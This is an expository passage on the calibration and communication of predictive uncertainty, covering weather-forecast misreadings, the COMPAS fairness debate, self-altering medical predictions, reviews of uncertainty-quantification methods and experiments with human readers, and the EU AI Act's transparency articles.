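Weather forecasters have the longest record of checking their probabilities against outcomes. When Brier checked rain forecasts in 1950, the high probabilities were still much too high. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed that by the 1970s, American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters have advantages that doctors and judges lack. They make many similar forecasts, they learn the outcomes within a day or two, and their forecasts don't affect the weather.

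Many people still misread the forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what the title phrase meant. They could choose rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. The last answer is correct, and about two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it. Only a fifth to a third chose it in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was 30% of the time. Several people, when asked to explain the phrase in their own words, said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

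Experience with such forecasts helped only slightly. Amsterdam had received them since 1975, yet most people there chose a wrong answer. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, asked a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany the same question, and most of them also got it wrong. The psychologist Susan Joslyn says in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that Americans make these mistakes too.

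Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misread forecasts that leave out the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage describes. They tell of a psychiatrist who warned patients of a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem from the antidepressant Prozac. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. They were less anxious when the psychiatrist said that three to five of every ten patients had such problems. Torabian and Urner similarly complain that users don't know which cases share a confidence value, but the problem is easier to fix in forecasts. A forecaster can describe "days like tomorrow" in a few words, while the cases that share a neural network's confidence value may have no short description.

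The misreading seems to have had little effect on one simple decision. People who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella on a short walk when the chance of rain reached 56% on average. The average was 54% for those who thought the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain, and 51% for those who thought it meant how much of the region would get rain. Under all three interpretations, a higher percentage is a reason to take an umbrella. The mistake matters more to someone planning an outdoor wedding, who may cancel because they think a 30% chance means it will certainly rain somewhere or for part of the day.

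People misread hurricane maps in a similar way. The US National Hurricane Center has long drawn a cone around a storm's predicted path, wide enough to have contained the storm's centre in about two-thirds of its forecasts over the previous five years. The centre leaves the cone about a third of the time, and wind and flooding can reach far beyond the cone even when the centre stays inside. Yet many people think the cone shows the size of the storm or the limits of the danger. As AI models make track forecasts more accurate, a cone drawn this way will become narrower, but the centre will still leave it about as often. More people will then live outside the cone, so those who assume they are safe there could be misled more often.

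### Criminal risk scores and unequal errors

COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

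| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Share arrested again among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Share rated higher risk among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%). ProPublica answered that this comparison reflected the point of view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals would see the tool very differently.

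Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these two findings are connected. She confirms that COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, in the sense that black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate. (The scores are not probabilities, so a 7 doesn't stand for 70%.) Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of higher-risk ratings that turn out right, FPR the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders rated low risk. In any group,

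FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is the same in two groups but p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same.

Suppose a tool gives every defendant either 0.60 or 0.20, and both values are perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 100 people. A court treats 0.60 as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Given 0.60 | 75 (45 reoffend) | 25 (15 reoffend) |
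| Given 0.20 | 25 (5 reoffend) | 75 (15 reoffend) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The tool rates people with the same risk alike, but people in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely as those in group B to be rated high risk. A tool with group A's error rates in both groups would rate 27 of group B's 30 reoffenders and 42 of its 70 other members as high risk. Only 39% of those high-risk ratings would be right, compared with 60% in group A, so a judge would have reason to take a high-risk rating less seriously for members of group B.

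Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A tool can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

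The result follows from a little algebra. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and therefore p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y.

If x is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y must be 0, so every prediction is certain and correct. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions.

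The theorem does not determine which condition a court should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that the harm depends on what a court does with the rating. Unequal false positive rates are a serious problem if a high-risk rating leads to jail, but they matter less if it leads to support, as when some officials use such scores to decide who gets help.

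Scores calibrated by race can still be miscalibrated by sex. Among people rated high risk (8 to 10), 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, so the same rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The base rates are open to question. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake ProPublica made in assembling its data raised the measured overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers the share of people rated higher-risk who reoffended, but hardly changes the error rates central to ProPublica's case. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest members of one group more often than members of another for the same behaviour, a tool can be calibrated for arrests in both groups and still overstate the first group's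 risk of committing crimes.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a medical risk estimate can change the outcome it predicts. A doctor who sees a high risk of a heart attack tries to prevent one, and if the treatment works, the estimate looks too high. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found signs of this in a large group of US patients. The pooled cohort equations (PCE) overestimated risk in the whole group. Among people who had not taken statins, the PCE estimates were close to the observed rates except at the highest risks, while the PREVENT estimates were too low.

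A doctor considering a statin needs to know the patient's risk of a heart attack without one. Suppose that 1,000 similar patients would each have an 8% risk without treatment, and that half of them take a statin that lowers it to 6%. Of the 1,000, 70 have a heart attack, so a model calibrated on their records predicts a 7% risk for such patients. If a clinic prescribes statins only when the predicted risk is at least 7.5%, it stops treating these patients and their rate of heart attacks rises to 8%, so the model is no longer calibrated for them.

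Comparing treated and untreated patients does not fully solve the problem, because doctors choose whom to treat. People who never took a statin may have been healthier than those who did, or less willing to see a doctor. The records alone cannot show what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help turn a false alarm into a recorded case. They consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and all four health systems had already used alerts from the old one. But a stable rate could also mean that the alerts prevented some cases and added others to the records. The study wasn't designed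 to test whether the alerts saved lives.

A judge who detains a defendant with a high risk score removes most opportunities for a new arrest, which makes the score look too high. ProPublica excluded time in jail from one of its analyses. That corrects for the lost opportunities but not for any effect of jail on what people do after their release.

Mass General Brigham ran the model silently, which kept its scores from influencing anyone. But doctors still treated patients on their own judgment, so Dutta and colleagues also tested the model using only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis. Under the definition used in training, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model was therefore worse at ranking patients when a warning would be most useful.

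A silent test cannot show whether seeing the scores would improve care. To test this, a hospital could show the confidence value to a randomly chosen half of its doctors and keep everything else the same, including alerts and treatment rules. The Swedish trial came closest to this design, but along with providing the score, it changed the number of radiologists and added marks to the images.

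## What reviews of research and practice report

The experiments and hospital records described so far each cover a few systems. Reviews gather many studies, so they can show what developers usually test and leave out.

### Methods for estimating uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification, a branch of machine learning, develops ways to estimate how reliable a model's predictions are. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) sorts the methods for neural networks by how they produce the estimate and how much of the network they involve.

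Bayesian methods treat a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as uncertain. They use a probability distribution over possible weights and average the resulting predictions. Developers can calculate this average exactly only for the simplest networks, so they approximate it for the rest. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the approximations that need the least computation, runs a single network several times and randomly switches off different parts of it each time.

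A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant as 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.40. The average is 0.70, and the disagreement between the networks is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Single-pass methods run one network only once. Some of them measure how far a new case lies from the training data. Post-hoc methods, such as recalibration and conformal prediction, work on the output of a trained model. The table gives Gillis and Trappenberg's ratings for some common methods.

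| Method | Training cost | Runs per prediction | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (variational approximation) | Twice that of one network | Several | Medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | Several | Medium |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks | Several | High |
| BatchEnsemble, a cheap substitute for an ensemble | One network | One | Low |
| Single-pass methods based on distance from the training data | About one network | One | Medium to high |
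| Recalibration after training | Held-out cases only | One | Better only on data like the held-out cases |

Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that deep ensembles and their extensions still set the standard, and that good single-pass methods achieve much of the same quality with less computation. The survey's ratings are less informative than they look. "High" means comparable to deep ensembles, so deep ensembles could hardly have received any other rating. The supporting studies used different networks, datasets and kinds of change in the data, and for five methods the survey inferred the rating mainly from how the method works. Much of the ensembles' apparent advantage also comes from their extra computation, so Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use the same amount.

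The last row matters most to a hospital that buys a finished model, because the developer's held-out cases may come from elsewhere. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) gives deployment in a different hospital as an example of unfamiliar data.

Older surveys covered many of the same methods but arranged them differently. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one from 2023 that groups methods by network design, and one from 2021 that has a very large bibliography but few direct comparisons. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) groups methods by the source of uncertainty they address, such as the data or the model.

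Grouping uncertainty by source helps only if a method can tell the sources apart. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed 53 papers, mostly on recordings of the heart, brain, muscles or eyes. They conclude that current methods cannot reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in classification. Estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and the methods fail to detect epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is high. In principle, a doctor should respond to aleatoric uncertainty by making a new recording and to epistemic uncertainty by asking a colleague to read the existing one. De Jong and colleagues consider this infeasible for now because the methods may mislabel the uncertainty.

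### How little the surveys cover human readers

Gillis and Trappenberg begin their survey with the hope that when a model reports high uncertainty, a person can intervene before a decision is made. None of the survey's 17 sections examines how people interpret such reports. It covers two uses of uncertainty in detail, detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer, and a computer can do both by comparing a number with a threshold.

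Surveys of language models have a similar emphasis. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2025) covers applications from chatbots to robots. Zhang, Cui and colleagues, in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe how uncertainty can control a model's behaviour, for example by prompting it to correct itself. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) goes further than most by including decision-making under uncertainty, though it still focuses on methods for deep learning.

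The intended use affects which method is suitable. de Jong and colleagues distinguish four uses in medicine:

- A doctor sees the uncertainty alongside the prediction, so it has to be interpretable.
- The model decides alone when it is certain and otherwise passes the case to a doctor, so the uncertainty only has to separate right predictions from wrong ones.
- Developers use the uncertainty to improve the model, and no doctor needs to understand it.
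- The hospital orders another test when the model is uncertain, so the model's uncertainty should match the doctor's.

They conclude that promising methods exist but that researchers still need to study how people interact with them in clinics.

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, checked how researchers evaluate methods for language models. They selected 40 papers whose stated aim was to help users make decisions, and found that studies with people were rare. They also examined the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used:

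| Property of the benchmark | Benchmarks (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Tests factual questions or common sense | 17 |
| Offers a fixed set of answers | 15 |
| Has a meaningful connection to a real task | 6 |
| Is also realistic in its inputs and difficult for people | 2 |
| Deliberately includes questions with more than one right answer | 1 |
| Involves decisions with harmful consequences | 0 |

By comparison, only 6.3% of the requests in one large collection of real conversations with language models were factual questions. The zero in the last row is debatable, since two of the benchmarks contain medical questions, but answering a written question is very different from treating a patient. The benchmarks also rarely contain aleatoric uncertainty, because a trivia question has one answer. Two patients with identical symptoms may have different illnesses, so a method could do well on most of these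 tests and still be bad at estimating the kind of risk that a doctor or lender faces.

The related field of explainable AI, which tries to show why a model made a prediction, has the same gap. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 237 relevant papers that used terms suggesting a test with people, and 54% of them had run one. The figure in the title is the share of all explainable AI papers that were found to have run such a test. It is based on a keyword search, so it misses studies with people that did not use the expected words.

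### Reviews of communicating uncertainty

Most research on how people understand uncertainty has been done outside machine learning. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) organises this research by who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect.

For a skin-cancer model, "who" includes the company that built the model and the doctor who tells the patient the number. "What" includes direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, and indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence. A 70% chance of malignancy expresses direct uncertainty, while a note that the training data held few lesions of this type would express indirect uncertainty. Such a note would have distinguished the two patients in the first section who both received 0.70, one with a common lesion and one with a rare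 one. "Form" covers nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty, from a full probability distribution to a denial that any uncertainty exists. "Effect" covers understanding, emotion, trust and decisions.

Experts often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. A review by Van der Bles and colleagues found only limited research on whether this happens. Some of it suggests that openness about uncertainty does not necessarily put people off, although reactions vary with the person and the format. The review's detailed examples come from economic statistics and climate change, so it is weaker evidence about doctors who see a new confidence value for every patient.

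*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes communication meant to inform people from communication meant to persuade them. Persuasion succeeds when people do what the communicator wanted, while informing succeeds when they understand the evidence and find it helpful and trustworthy, which is harder to measure. By this distinction, the deliberately exaggerated confidence values in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment were persuasion. The accuracy of participants' final answers showed whether the persuasion worked, but not whether participants understood how reliable the AI was.

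Even an accurate number can influence people through its format. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues report several such effects:

- People generally see a risk of "5%" as smaller than "1 in 20".
- They see "1 in 20" as smaller than "10 in 200".
- They may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number.
- They are more likely to choose a treatment with a 95% survival rate than one with a 5% death rate.

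The review recommends giving numbers as well as words, using the same denominator throughout, and stating both sides of a risk. A confidence display could follow this advice with "70 of 100 such lesions are malignant and 30 are benign". The review also recommends testing each message on its intended audience. It is a selective overview.

Bhatt and colleagues connect this research to machine learning by treating uncertainty as a form of transparency. Developers who want to make a model transparent usually try to explain its predictions. A doctor who reads an explanation may still be unsure whether the model has enough information about the case, and a confidence value can indicate this. Bhatt and colleagues consider calibration a precondition, because a badly calibrated value misinforms people about the model.

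Different people use the same uncertainty estimates for different purposes. In a breast-cancer example from Bhatt and colleagues, doctors make diagnoses, patients want to understand them, and a review board compares doctors' decisions across hospitals. Even good estimates can be useless if they are displayed poorly. If a model predicts the stage of a patient's cancer with a 95% interval, and the intervals of many healthy patients include early-stage cancer, doctors may decide that the model is too vague and always overrule it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the model's predictions, might work better. It would look more precise, but the display would have to make clear that a well-calibrated range of this kind misses the true value half the time.

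Bhatt and colleagues also call epistemic uncertainty "direct" and aleatoric uncertainty "indirect". Van der Bles and colleagues use the same words for a different distinction, so readers of both reviews can easily confuse the two distinctions.

### Reviews of experiments with people

Reviews of experiments on human-AI decisions do not clearly establish whether showing the AI's confidence helps. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes earlier results as mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises experiments in which confidence values changed how often people accepted advice but did not improve their decisions. In one, by Rechkemmer and Yin, the AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but whether they followed those answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed.

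Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched more systematically and found 729 results, of which 22 were experiments that objectively measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. The studies tried various ways to improve how people rely on AI. Seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative one, and six no explicit effect.

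These counts do not show whether the measures usually work or fail, because they give a small experiment with a tiny effect the same weight as a large experiment with a big one. The studies also covered tasks from education to sport, 7 of the 22 used a simulated AI, and 20 used novices, so the review provides little evidence about doctors or judges. It left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Those experiments include some of the best-known evidence on confidence values, such as the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy.

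Raees and Papangelis found that researchers do not agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. In the earlier example, two rules for counting over-reliance gave 60% and 77% for the same doctor. If two experiments used different rules, a reviewer could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the display.

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. This average doesn't isolate the effect of confidence values.

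Averages across different tasks can also hide opposite effects. Suppose a confidence display raises accuracy by 6 percentage points in five experiments where people have information the AI lacks, and lowers it by 6 points in five experiments where they have no such information. The average effect is zero, which would mislead a hospital in either situation. More experiments of both kinds would make the average more precise without making it more useful to the hospital.

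Medical reviewers face this problem when they combine results for different models. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* compares three meta-analyses of models that predict high blood pressure. Two of them separated machine learning from traditional models:

| Meta-analysis | AUROC, traditional models | AUROC, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Schjerven (2024) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Chowdhury (2022) | 0.75 | 0.76 |

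Machine learning looks clearly better in the first row and hardly better in the second. In all three meta-analyses, chance explained 1% or less of the variation between results, because the models, patients and forecast periods differed so much. According to the review, a combined figure therefore does not estimate how well a particular model will work in a particular population.

A review's selection criteria can also make a field look more uniform than it is. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) examines how researchers evaluate confidence in text that language models generate. It narrowed 600 papers with relevant words in their titles to 67, partly by excluding papers with a "very specific, unique or unconventional evaluation method". The remaining papers are easier to compare, but they cannot show how often researchers use unusual methods.

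### How often papers report calibration

According to *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, systematic reviews of published medical models have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination, whether they use machine learning or traditional statistics. This matters because, in the paper's own comparison of models for blood clots in deep veins, models with similar discrimination differed substantially in calibration and gave the same people very different risks.

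Reporting of calibration varies by topic. *Risk prediction models for non-invasive ventilation failure* covers 11 studies of patients with chronic lung disease. Only 4 (36%) reported calibration, and all 4 relied on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which Van Calster and colleagues advise against. In *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, 20 of 24 studies of people with diabetes (83%) reported calibration, and 18 of those included a plot. But 20 of the 24 had not tested their model on outside data, so even a good plot was weak evidence that the model would be calibrated at another hospital.

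*Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction* describes a "near-complete absence" of calibration checks and decision curves in oral cancer studies. The reviewers also found few studies of whether a model would change treatment, so a surgeon would have little basis for acting on the predicted risks.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* discusses ten earlier reviews of such models and notes that eight never mentioned calibration.

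These percentages come from small groups of published papers on particular illnesses, so they are not estimates for medicine as a whole or for products on sale. A company can sell a model without publishing a calibration plot, and two of the products described earlier, Moleanalyzer-Pro and Epic's sepsis model, display scores that are not probabilities.

In a broader audit, *How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?*, Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues (2022) checked 496 papers from late 2019 in seven fields, from climate science to political science. They looked for uncertainty from four sources: the outcome data, the explanatory data, the model's estimated parameters and the model's structure. No field dealt with all four consistently. The fields were weakest on the explanatory data. Even in oceanography and climate science, which did best here, only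 about a quarter of papers reported uncertainty from that source.

Leaving out a source of uncertainty can change a conclusion. Simmonds and colleagues cite a 2019 report of steep insect declines in Germany. When other researchers allowed for uncertainty about the model's structure, only one of five reported declines remained clear.

A missing figure is sometimes justified, however. If a model predicts illness from a blood-pressure reading, the doctor will enter a reading with the same kind of measurement error as those used to build the model, so the researchers don't need to estimate the "true" pressure. The audit covers uncertainty about a model's inputs and results, not the calibration of its predictions for individual cases, so a paper could report all four sources without ever comparing predicted risks with outcomes.

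### What guidelines and laws ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline, lists what researchers should report about a medical prediction model, including how they measured its performance (for example, "discrimination, calibration, clinical utility"). Reviewers have begun to use it as a standard. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* urges researchers to follow it strictly and to routinely report calibration curves, intercepts, slopes and Brier scores. But TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper can comply with it even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as the paper reports this.

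In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance recommending what companies should submit about the design and performance of AI-enabled devices. The agency's guidance documents state that they "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", so guidance alone cannot require a company to provide calibrated confidence values.

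The European Union's AI Act is binding. Articles 13 to 15 apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system too much.
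- Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers can find the dates in force in the amended text.

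None of the three articles mentions calibration. A provider could state a model's accuracy truthfully while the model's confidence values were far too high. The best argument for reading the articles as requiring calibration is based on Article 13. If a screen shows "95% likely to be malignant" and only 60% of such lesions are, a doctor cannot interpret the output correctly, however accurate the labels are. The argument is weaker for a system that shows only a label, so a provider might remove the confidence value instead of calibrating it.
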